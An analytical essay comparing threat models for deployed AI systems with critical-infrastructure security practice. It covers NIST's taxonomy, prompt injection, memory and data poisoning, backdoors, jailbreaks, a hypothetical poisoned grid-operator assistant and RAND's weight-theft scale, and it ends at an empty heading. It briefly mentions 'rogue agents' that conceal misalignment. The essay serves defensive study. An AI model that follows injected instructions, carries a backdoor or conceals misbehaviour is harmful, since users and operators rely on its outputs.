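# Adversarial threat models for deployed AI systems, compared with security practice for critical infrastructure

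## Threat models, deployed AI systems and critical systems

A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what the defender takes on trust. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a lock that stops a burglar won't stop an employee with a key. Researchers, companies and governments now publish threat models for deployed AI systems, meaning models in use together with their instructions, tools, memory, data sources, safeguards and hosting. Power grids, nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure are an obvious comparison, because their operators have long had to decide which attackers to plan for. Nuclear regulators specify what kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat.

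Attacks on AI systems differ from attacks that use AI. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing emails is attacking with AI, while one who hides text in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant leaks private messages is attacking the AI itself. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, counts both as relevant to services such as power and water. The subject here is attacks on AI, though the two kinds overlap. People who get a chatbot to drop its safeguards often do so to attack somebody else with it, and a thief may copy a model for the same reason.

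### The four parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines threat models for internet standards in a way that is still useful. A threat model describes the capabilities that a designer assumes an attacker has, in terms of information, computing power and control of the system. It also identifies which threats concern the designer and which are out of scope. Some threats have to be out of scope because a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker can defeat nearly every system, so a designer who excludes none is promising security that nobody can provide.

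A full threat model covers the assets, the attackers, their access and abilities, and the trust assumptions. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents (systems that act through tools as well as producing text), is a typical example. The assets include local files, passwords, the agent's memory, the outside services the agent can reach, and the logs. Hostile input may come from a user, a web page, a plug-in, a code repository or another agent. The design assumes that the host application and the mechanism that enforces the software's rules can be trusted, and the paper says it does not attempt to solve language-model safety in general.

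How well a defence works depends on trust assumptions that are easy to overlook. In Rescorla and Korver's example, the internet, designers generally assume that the two communicating computers are uncompromised, and that the attacker controls almost everything between them and can read, delete, alter or forge any message. Encryption works well under those assumptions. If one of those computers is compromised, encryption protects very little, because the attacker can, for example, read a message before the sender's machine encrypts it. Rescorla and Korver called defence in that case extraordinarily difficult, though a good design can still limit the damage.

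Engineers usually sort possible harm to an asset under three goals. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Integrity means data, or a system's behaviour, stays as its rightful owner intended. Availability means legitimate users can use the system when they need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, keeps roughly this list for AI and adds enabling misuse, an attacker's aim that matters especially for generative models. It means getting around the owner's limits on the output. This aim fits awkwardly with the others because the attacker may be a paying customer, no secret need leak, and the system keeps running.

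Systems that control physical equipment add safety as a fourth goal. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with partners at home and in six other countries, reserves the word for physical harm to people or property. AI researchers use it more loosely. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, applies it to any misbehaviour when nobody involved is malicious. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), integrity and availability typically come before confidentiality in industrial systems, and safety overrides all three. An office can shut down a compromised server to stop a leak, but a shutdown at a waterworks may itself cause harm.

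### What an attacker could gain at each part of an AI system

A model is a large set of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Rescorla points out that breaking in to take them is a conventional cyberattack, a risk for any secret stored on a connected computer. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it requires no break-in. It counts as an attack when someone does it against the provider's terms to copy the model's capabilities. This produces an imitation without giving the attacker the original weights.

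Developers steer a model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before the user's input. An attacker who extracts it learns how the developer configured the product, sometimes including its policies. Rescorla repeats advice from OWASP, a software security organisation, that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The safeguards are instead training that makes the model refuse some requests, and filters on inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. People who download an openly published model hardly need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the filters and retrain the model not to refuse.

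Many systems also fetch documents, web pages or emails while they answer. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text that the system treats as data. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives through a web page, email or file. Vassilev and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for a user who directly overrides the developer's instructions. They trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and they liken it to the flaw behind a decades-old family of database attacks. Rescorla judges that nobody yet knows how to defend against prompt injection robustly.

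What an attacker can gain from an injection depends on the tools the model can use. The model produces text requesting an action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and ordinary software carries it out, often with the user's credentials. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) therefore puts a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of a system, between the model and its tools. It trusts the tools and treats the model as an "untrusted parser and planner". The attacker in this threat model controls content but not code, and wants the model to request something like a redirected payout. The paper assumes the injection will work and examines whether the surrounding software then executes the request, which is the sensible approach if no robust defence against injection exists.

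An AI system's memory gives an attacker more time to influence it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) uses an email assistant as its test case and treats the user and developer as trusted and outside data as untrusted. The assistant automatically saves memories from past conversations, so hostile text that it reads once can influence it across many later sessions, even after the original message is gone.

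An attacker can also act before the product exists, through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and everyone who later builds on the model may inherit it. Once the model is deployed, whoever runs the computers that host it can see the queries and alter the answers, and a customer has no real way to verify what happens there.

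Rescorla describes a deployed AI system as involving many mutually suspicious parties: the model provider, the sources of its training data, the customers, and the suppliers of outside data and services. Misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave. Large networked systems had this problem before AI, but their software was largely predictable. A language model may respond differently when the same input is repeated or slightly changed, so good behaviour in testing gives less assurance of good behaviour in use.

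### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health and finance whose failure would seriously harm the public. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), computers that, unlike office information technology, monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, machines and trains. OT used to run in isolation on specialised hardware. According to NIST, operators then adopted standard computers and network protocols and connected OT to business systems, which added capabilities but removed much of the isolation.

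One incident that NIST tells operators to expect is an attacker sending false information to the people at the controls, either to disguise a change or to prompt them into a harmful action. An attacker who can deceive these people may not need to touch the equipment, and the threat exists even where no AI is involved.

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site using the Purdue Model, a stack of levels with sensors and motors at level 0 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive machine learning mostly in levels 0 to 3, where it might flag a generator that is wearing out. Language models typically belong to the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. CISA also advises, almost without qualification, against using language models to make safety decisions. A chatbot is therefore more likely to advise staff than to control equipment.

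### A worked example: the grid operator's assistant

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario involving such an assistant. A transmission operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, buys an AI assistant from a vendor to help with incident triage (deciding what needs attention first), maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An adversary tampers with something upstream, and at a bad moment the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks like procedure. The action stresses neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and slow the recovery.

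The scenario does not specify the point of entry, which could be a document source, a documentation channel or a model update. Suppose it is a document source.

The most important assets to protect are the safety of line crews and the public, and the equipment itself. The company also wants correct advice in the control room (integrity) and an assistant that responds during an emergency (availability). It wants to keep the grid notes and incident tickets confidential because, as CISA warns, network diagrams and similar engineering records have lasting value to an adversary.

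The attacker could be almost any of the types that Thapa and colleagues consider, from opportunists and criminals to insiders and state-sponsored groups. Their access is limited to changing the content of one source. They cannot log in to the control network, alter the assistant's software or retrain the model.

The company takes everything else on trust. It trusts the vendor, the model and its updates, the remaining documents, and the software that fetches them. It also relies on the separation between the business network and the network that moves the switches, and on its own staff to notice bad advice.

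On those assumptions, defensive effort should focus on who can edit the documents, where each one came from, and whether a recommendation rests on a single source. A defence against prompt injection would address only the cases where the altered page contains a hidden command. If the page instead presents a wrong switching sequence as fact, a model that summarises it accurately would repeat the error, even if the system separated instructions from data perfectly.

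If the company also stops trusting the vendor's updates, the threat model must cover an intruder in the vendor's systems and a hostile vendor. Clean documents no longer ensure accurate answers, because an altered model can misreport them. Acceptance tests lose much of their value, since a model with a backdoor can behave normally until its trigger appears. A provider that hosts the model remotely can change its behaviour at will, as Rescorla notes, and can even target particular users. Running the model on the company's own computers removes some of that power, but nobody can establish that a model is harmless by inspecting its weights. There may also be more victims, because a bad update could reach every utility that bought the product, while a falsified internal manual misleads only one company.

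Most of the security plan changes when the assumed attack comes through a vendor's update instead of the operator's documents, even though the assistant, the grid and the attacker's aim stay the same. The operator then has to rely on the purchase contract and the fallback plan rather than on checks of the document store. CISA tells operators to demand details of how vendors build AI into their products and where they host the models, to keep control over switching AI features off, and to make sure that any process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Contract clauses cannot replace checks on the manuals, which can find false pages but not bad updates.

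Smaller changes to the assistant also matter. If it has persistent memory, correcting the manual may not fix the problem, because the false content may remain in that memory. If it can operate switches directly, a bad recommendation no longer passes through the only person who might have stopped it. This is one reason CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

Relying on that human is also an assumption, perhaps the weakest in the scenario. In the example from Thapa and colleagues, the operator is in the loop and approves the unsafe action anyway. Checking the assistant's advice against the same falsified manual would not have helped. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, a vibration sensor or their own senses. This works only if the attacker has not also compromised those instruments.

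## Taxonomies and formal definitions of the attacker

The attacker in the grid example could edit one document source and do nothing else. Anyone who writes a threat model has to decide what the attacker can do, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the nearest thing to a standard list of options. Once researchers have defined an attacker, they can work out what follows if somebody has those powers, sometimes with mathematical certainty. This kind of theory can't show whether anybody has those powers or wants to use them.

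### The NIST classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They first divide systems into predictive AI, which sorts or scores its input (as a spam filter does), and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An attacker may want to damage a predictive system's availability, integrity or privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality). The taxonomy lists enabling misuse as a goal only for generative systems, since a spam filter has no forbidden output for a user to unlock.

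The life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment, and with generative AI different organisations often handle them. Capabilities are the things an attacker controls, and the lists for predictive and generative AI differ:

| What the attacker controls | Predictive AI | Generative AI | What this allows, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Yes | Yes | Data poisoning |
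| The labels on that data | Yes | Not listed | Teaching the model wrong answers |
| The model's weights | Yes | Yes | Planting a backdoor |
| The training software | Yes | Not listed | Planting a backdoor |
| The inputs to be classified | Yes | Not listed | Getting malware past a detector |
| Documents or pages read during use | Not listed | Yes | Indirect prompt injection |
| Queries to the model | Yes | Yes | Learning about the model from its answers |

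A defender can use a list of attacker capabilities to see what an attack would require. In a typical backdoor attack on a predictive model, for instance, the attacker must control both the training data and a later input. Indirect prompt injection requires control only of something the model will read, such as a web page, which anyone can publish. The victim is often the system's user.

The last part of the classification is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, but defend white-box analysis as a way to test a system against the worst case.

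The taxonomy has a large, acknowledged gap because it leaves attacks on the computers and platforms underneath an AI system to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. It covers an attacker who infers facts about a model by querying it but not one who copies the weights from a server, even though the second attacker obtains more.

### ATLAS and the OWASP list for agents

ATLAS is a well-known catalogue of attack techniques against AI, modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. MITRE (2023), the US non-profit that runs both, bases ATLAS on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. Analysts use it to assess threats, rehearse attacks on their own systems and report new attacks. One early case study describes an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

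*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is much shorter and helps developers decide which risks to address first. It gives advice on reducing ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and forged messages between agents. Another is an agent whose confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, as happened in the grid scenario. The tenth, "rogue agents", covers misalignment and concealment by the agent itself, which can occur without an attacker.

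OWASP says that these "are not theoretical risks", and its announcement gives a named example for six of the ten. It gives none for abused credentials, forged messages, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Those four may well have happened somewhere, but the announcement is weak evidence that they have.

### The attacker as a formula

Lists can't support a proof. For that, researchers need an exact statement of what the attacker may do, and the classical one comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They consider a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, and set its developer this problem:

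$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

In this formula, the input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. The model's weights are *θ*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change *δ* from the permitted set *S* to the input. The inner "max" means that the attacker picks the change that makes the loss largest.

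The symbol 𝔼 is an average over inputs and labels drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of ordinary data. The result, which Mądry and colleagues call *ρ*, is the average loss when every input takes its worst permitted form. The outer "min" represents the developer choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

Suppose *S* allows three versions of a photograph: the original, with a loss of 0.1, and two altered copies, with losses of 0.4 and 3. Ordinary training uses the original's loss of 0.1, while this formula uses 3 because the attacker would choose the copy with the highest loss.

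If *ρ* is close to zero, practically no permitted change will fool the model, regardless of the attacker's skill or search method. That is a strong guarantee for AI security, where most defences are trusted because nobody has broken them yet. But it covers only the changes in *S*. For images, researchers commonly define *S* to let each pixel change by up to a small amount, and a model that withstands all such changes may still fail if somebody sticks tape on the object.

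The inner maximum is usually impossible to calculate for a large network. Mądry and colleagues searched for it using gradients, which show the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of five examples, and the worst losses they found clustered closely together. From this they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, but they conceded that a rare, much worse change could still exist.

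Their results also show how much measured accuracy depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. On a standard set of small photographs, their best model classified 46% of images correctly against the strongest white-box attacker they tried, and more than 64% against attackers without access to its internals.

Mądry and colleagues compare their attacker to the one in modern cryptography, where designers assume limits on the attacker's computing power but not on their ingenuity. The method is similar, but cryptography has got further with it. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to cryptography's. Randomised smoothing does give provable protection for some inputs, but again only against changes below a certain size.

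### Why the permitted set is hard to define for language and agents

For images, a small numerical change roughly corresponds to one that a person would not notice. Text has no equivalent measure, because letters and words are discrete and cannot be changed by one per cent. Vassilev and colleagues add that an altered text has to keep its meaning. Inserting "not" into a switching instruction reverses it, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning unchanged. They also cite an attack that got past a chatbot's refusals by altering only how a forbidden word looked on the page, which kept the request's meaning but made its characters very different.

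One could define *S* by meaning instead, but then somebody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. With many texts to compare, that judge would probably be another language model, which an attacker can also try to fool.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, offer a looser scheme that suits language better. It describes five degrees of freedom:

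- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect.
- The attacker may change it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- The attacker may write any input that wouldn't look suspicious to a person.
- The attacker may write any input that carries a particular payload, such as a program that still does its damage.
- The attacker may write anything.

The falsified manual in the grid scenario belongs to the third case, because engineers also read it. A web page that only an AI agent reads belongs to the last case. Mądry's formula fits the first case, because it covers small changes to a given picture.

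The other terms in the formula are also hard to apply to agents. There is often no original *x* to alter, because the attacker writes the email from scratch. There is no single correct *y* either, because an assistant can handle most requests in several acceptable ways. The loss depends on what the agent's tools can do, so a redirected payment matters far more than a clumsy summary. An average over ordinary data is a poor measure of risk if the attacker can choose when to attack and needs to succeed only once.

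In practice, researchers test agents against a finite collection of attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack achieves the attacker's goal. This gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, because the worst attack tested may be much weaker than the worst one available.

### Are the attackers in research realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues devised their scheme as part of an argument that papers on defending against altered inputs had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a copyright detector. The pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible, because the viewers want the stream too and will accept a cropped picture. A defence against only invisible changes would not address this attack.

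In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia raised a different objection. They couldn't identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Apruzzese's team's main case, as described by Vassilev and colleagues, was a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the team found 100 that attackers had disguised with simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

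That is useful evidence, but the sample is biased because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. It excludes pages disguised well enough that the detector confidently misclassified them, which are the cases where one would look for a sophisticated attacker.

Other papers have extended the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't see into and normally can't query. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had called "real-world", mostly ATLAS case studies. Some wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted, while others had been carried out by academics without malice, and it was unclear who else would attempt them.

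In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to AI, this means that a defence should survive an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Gilmer and colleagues explain why this matters in terms of who moves first. If the attacker commits to a fixed method first, the defender can collect examples of its results and train a model to recognise them. If the defender moves first, as the developer of a product already on sale has done, the attacker can design around the defence, and there is no fixed pattern to learn.

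Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. One team got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and another defeated thirteen defences by adapting its attacks to each one.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle the whole dispute, though. Designers who follow it assume that the enemy knows the system but not the key, and it isn't obvious what the key of an AI model would be. If the weights are the nearest equivalent, then a white-box attacker who can compute gradients has the key and is stronger than the enemy Kerckhoffs assumed. Weights make a poor key in any case, because many developers publish them and a company can't replace a leaked model in minutes, as it could a leaked password.

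Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what attackers know, so it doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' objection to what papers allow attackers to do. The typical attacker in this research had complete knowledge of the model, which made it too strong, but was too weak in being limited to invisible changes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the gradient objection more directly. It suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. On this view, gradients make the search faster, and a model that fails against a gradient-based attack is probably also weak against random search. The answer is partial because the paper assumes this strategy and cites no case of an attacker using it.

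The argument over gradients matters less for language models than it did, because an attacker can hide an instruction in an email without any mathematics or inside knowledge. Attackers who want gradients can get them from an openly published model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks developed that way can carry over to closed models. Apruzzese's finding still supports spending a security budget first on defences against crude, low-effort attacks, but it is a poor reason to believe a vendor's claims about a defence tested only against those attacks.

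### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a fragment of a command, the database may run it. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. David C worries that engineers who know SQL injection will expect prompt injection to have a similar cure.

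Parameterised queries properly fix SQL injection. The developer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never treat the text as a command. According to David C, a language model can't separate the two this way, because it receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which parts are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

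The premise about tokens is correct, but it doesn't prove the conclusion on its own. Computer memory doesn't naturally separate instructions from data either, and engineers added mechanisms that enforce a separation, one of which David C mentions. Those mechanisms work because they apply exact rules to every input. A model trained to ignore instructions in data only tends to do so, and may succeed on a million emails and fail on the next. A better argument is that nobody has yet built such an exact rule into a language model, which leaves open whether somebody could. David C is inconsistent on this point, writing in one place that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and in another that the risk can't be fully mitigated.

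Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives the pessimistic view some support. If a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger that behavior. But the prompt may still be very hard to find, and most security consists of making attacks difficult.

The tasks people give these systems may be a bigger obstacle to separating instructions from data than tokens are. A website's developer knows in advance which part of a query is the command, but a user who tells an assistant to "do what Anna asks in her email" turns the email into instructions. A fixed rule that emails are always data would work only if the product refused that request.

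The two sides largely agree on remedies. David C recommends exact, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and repeats the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections will happen. A privilege limit of this kind resembles a parameterised query, except that it goes around the model instead of inside it. Unlike a parameterised query, which takes nothing away from a website, it makes the assistant much less useful, because the assistant loses its powers whenever it reads outside text.

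### What the taxonomies leave out

None of these schemes shows how likely an attack is. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave aside how organisations should make decisions about using AI in light of the attacks, and they don't recommend how much risk to accept. They also list attackers' capabilities without grading the resources each one requires. "Control of training data", for example, might mean buying an expired web domain or bribing an engineer. RAND's classes of attacker and the levels in the industrial standard IEC 62443 at least grade attackers by resources.

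ATLAS comes closer, because it grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those that have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones as those that have worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" ones as those that have appeared in a real incident. A single incident is enough for the top grade, so a technique that criminals used once gets the same grade as one they use daily. The size of the catalogue doesn't show how common attacks are either. It held 66 main techniques in September 2025 and 101 by August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE moved to monthly releases and made contributing easier over roughly the same period. The growth may therefore simply reflect an increase in contributors.

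OWASP has made the most direct attempt to account for how often incidents occur, in its separate list for applications that use language models as components. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Its ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on the incidents alone.

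Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims didn't notice, or if the databases filed the attacks under another heading.

Practitioners underrated misinformation more than any other risk when their ratings were compared with the incident record. Misinformation here means false or misleading output that a person or another program acts on. Much of it involves no attacker, since models also make things up unprompted. A count that mixes accidents with attacks helps a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't give a threat modeler the probability of an attack.

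## Expert estimates of who could steal a model

MITRE and OWASP catalogue attacks, but their lists don't show what resources an attack requires or who has them. RAND, a US research organisation, tried to work this out for one asset, a model's weights, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report, based largely on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five classes and estimates what each could do to steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Former officials, journalists and AI companies now use its scale when they argue about whether a developer is secure enough.

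Most of the numbers behind the scale are expert judgements. RAND had few past cases to count, since it knew of only one leading model, or arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

### Why RAND looked only at weights

A model's weights contain the result of nearly everything its developer paid for. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Those prices are out of date, but the gap between them makes theft attractive, because a thief pays only to run the model.

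Weights are also easier to guard than most other secrets of an AI company. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the whole file, so the company can give its staff an interface that makes copying hard. By contrast, the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is compact enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building.

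RAND left out sabotage of a model, attacks that make it unavailable, and misuse by people with ordinary access. A developer could therefore reach the scale's highest level and still sell a model that anybody can jailbreak. The scale is also irrelevant to openly published models, since anyone can download them.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND calls its classes operational capacities and grades them by the resources behind a single operation:

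| Class | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general computer skills, several days and up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One security specialist, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced specialists, several months and up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
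| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The names are only examples, and the definitions take precedence, so a state agency running a low-budget, hurried operation might count as OC2.

The drawback of a single scale is that it combines money, skill and access, which attackers don't always have together. A disgruntled employee with the right password may have no budget or hacking skill, but still falls in OC3 alongside a criminal gang. RAND acknowledges that this class is especially mixed, as it includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists.

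Five security levels, RAND SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. A developer at RAND SL3, for example, has the protection that RAND thinks necessary against OC3 attackers. (The "security levels" in the industrial standard IEC 62443 are a different scale.) To decide which level should first require a defence, RAND asked which attackers could carry out the attack it blocks, then chose the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance. RAND adjusted the lists of defences through further rounds of consultation, partly so that if one defence failed, a second would still stand.

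### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which somebody could get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
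- human intelligence, which means working through people by bribery, pressure or infiltration

Only one of the nine categories, which includes distillation, is specific to AI. Security staff at a bank or an arms manufacturer would recognize the other eight. This fits Rescorla's view that stealing weights is a conventional cyberattack, although several of the categories involve much more than computers.

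RAND listed an attack vector if it met any of three criteria. The first was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, against any digital system. The second was that a majority of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, which is how several of the AI-specific vectors qualified. The third was testimony from several experts that real cases existed but weren't public. This applied to a few advanced methods used by states, and readers can't verify those cases themselves. RAND says that attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in practice, so the list has better support than the scores that go with it.

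### What a feasibility score means

RAND scored the feasibility of every attack vector for every attacker class, 190 combinations in all, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly represents the likelihood that one operation by that class would succeed using that vector.

The imagined victim is an average technology company with only the security that almost every company has, equivalent to RAND SL1. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND told the experts to assume that the victim has it. The imagined attacker is the member of the class best suited to the attack. For OC3, the score for an attack that needs inside access reflects an insider's ability, and the score for one that needs a large criminal network reflects a syndicate's, though there may be no single OC3 attacker who is good at both.

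An attack can succeed only if the victim has the weakness, the attacker is able to exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and the risk. Because of the last condition, the score depends partly on politics. A state might be able to send armed people into a data centre and still receive a low score because it would be unlikely to do so, and its willingness could change much faster than anybody's technical skill.

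An attack counts as a "success" if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Breaking into an office laptop that leads nowhere doesn't count. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that theft is likely. If a theft took three steps and each had an even chance of working, the whole plan would work one time in eight.

RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each complete operation had a one-in-ten chance of success, and results were independent, at least one of 20 operations would succeed about 88% of the time. Estimating the risk of theft therefore requires knowing how many attackers are trying and how often, which the scores don't include.

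RAND found eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company needs defences against these eight only if it worries about states, not just criminals and its own staff. "Feasible" here covers every score above 1, from vectors that the experts thought a state would be unlikely to use successfully to those they thought it could use at will. That is a sensible rule for planning defences, where missing an attack is worse than overpreparing, but it doesn't mean that states could probably carry out all eight.

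The scores also describe attacks on a weakly defended company, so they can't show how a well-defended one would fare. RAND's claim that SL4 is the protection needed against OC4 relies on a further judgement that a particular set of defences would be enough. RAND used interviews, workshops and reading, and didn't test that judgement by carrying out attacks.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

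The experts differed little about ordinary cyberattacks, which make up the first four of the nine categories. They also agreed much more about the capabilities of OC1 to OC3 than about those of OC4 and OC5. One likely reason is that security companies routinely investigate criminal break-ins and publish what they find, so the experts had seen much of the same evidence.

The experts' views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways into data or networks. They were especially divided over side channels, which reveal secrets through physical traces such as a machine's emissions, and over whether some attackers have a large supply of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

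The interviews showed an emerging consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND notes that insiders can contribute to attacks in many of the nine categories. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, but 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Those 18 were in a good position to know how much access their colleagues had, so their agreement on insiders deserves more weight than their opinions about foreign intelligence services.

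### Why detected attacks understate the threat

Counts of known break-ins would be a poor substitute for expert estimates because they would be too low, especially for the most capable attackers. RAND reports that most operations by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

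Estimates based on price can also understate the threat. An analyst might estimate that an exploit for a serious web browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and conclude that few attackers would spend that much on one target. But a state agency that already has the exploit can reuse it for far less.

RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. The weights would be much harder to protect from a company's own government if that government were prepared to use its powers at home.

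These are good reasons to raise an estimate, but they don't show by how much. Undetected attacks could be twice or a hundred times as common as detected ones. Somebody who gives no weight to the absence of known thefts can defend almost any figure. Six of the 32 interviewees were national security officials who specialised in information security, and they may well have known the answer for some vectors, but they couldn't share their evidence with the others.

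RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American infrastructure. It concludes from this that the rules and resources in those sectors don't reliably protect them against foreign states. If RAND is right, an AI company that copied the security of a typical power company would still be exposed to OC5 attackers, and probably to many OC4 attackers.

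### What the estimates can establish

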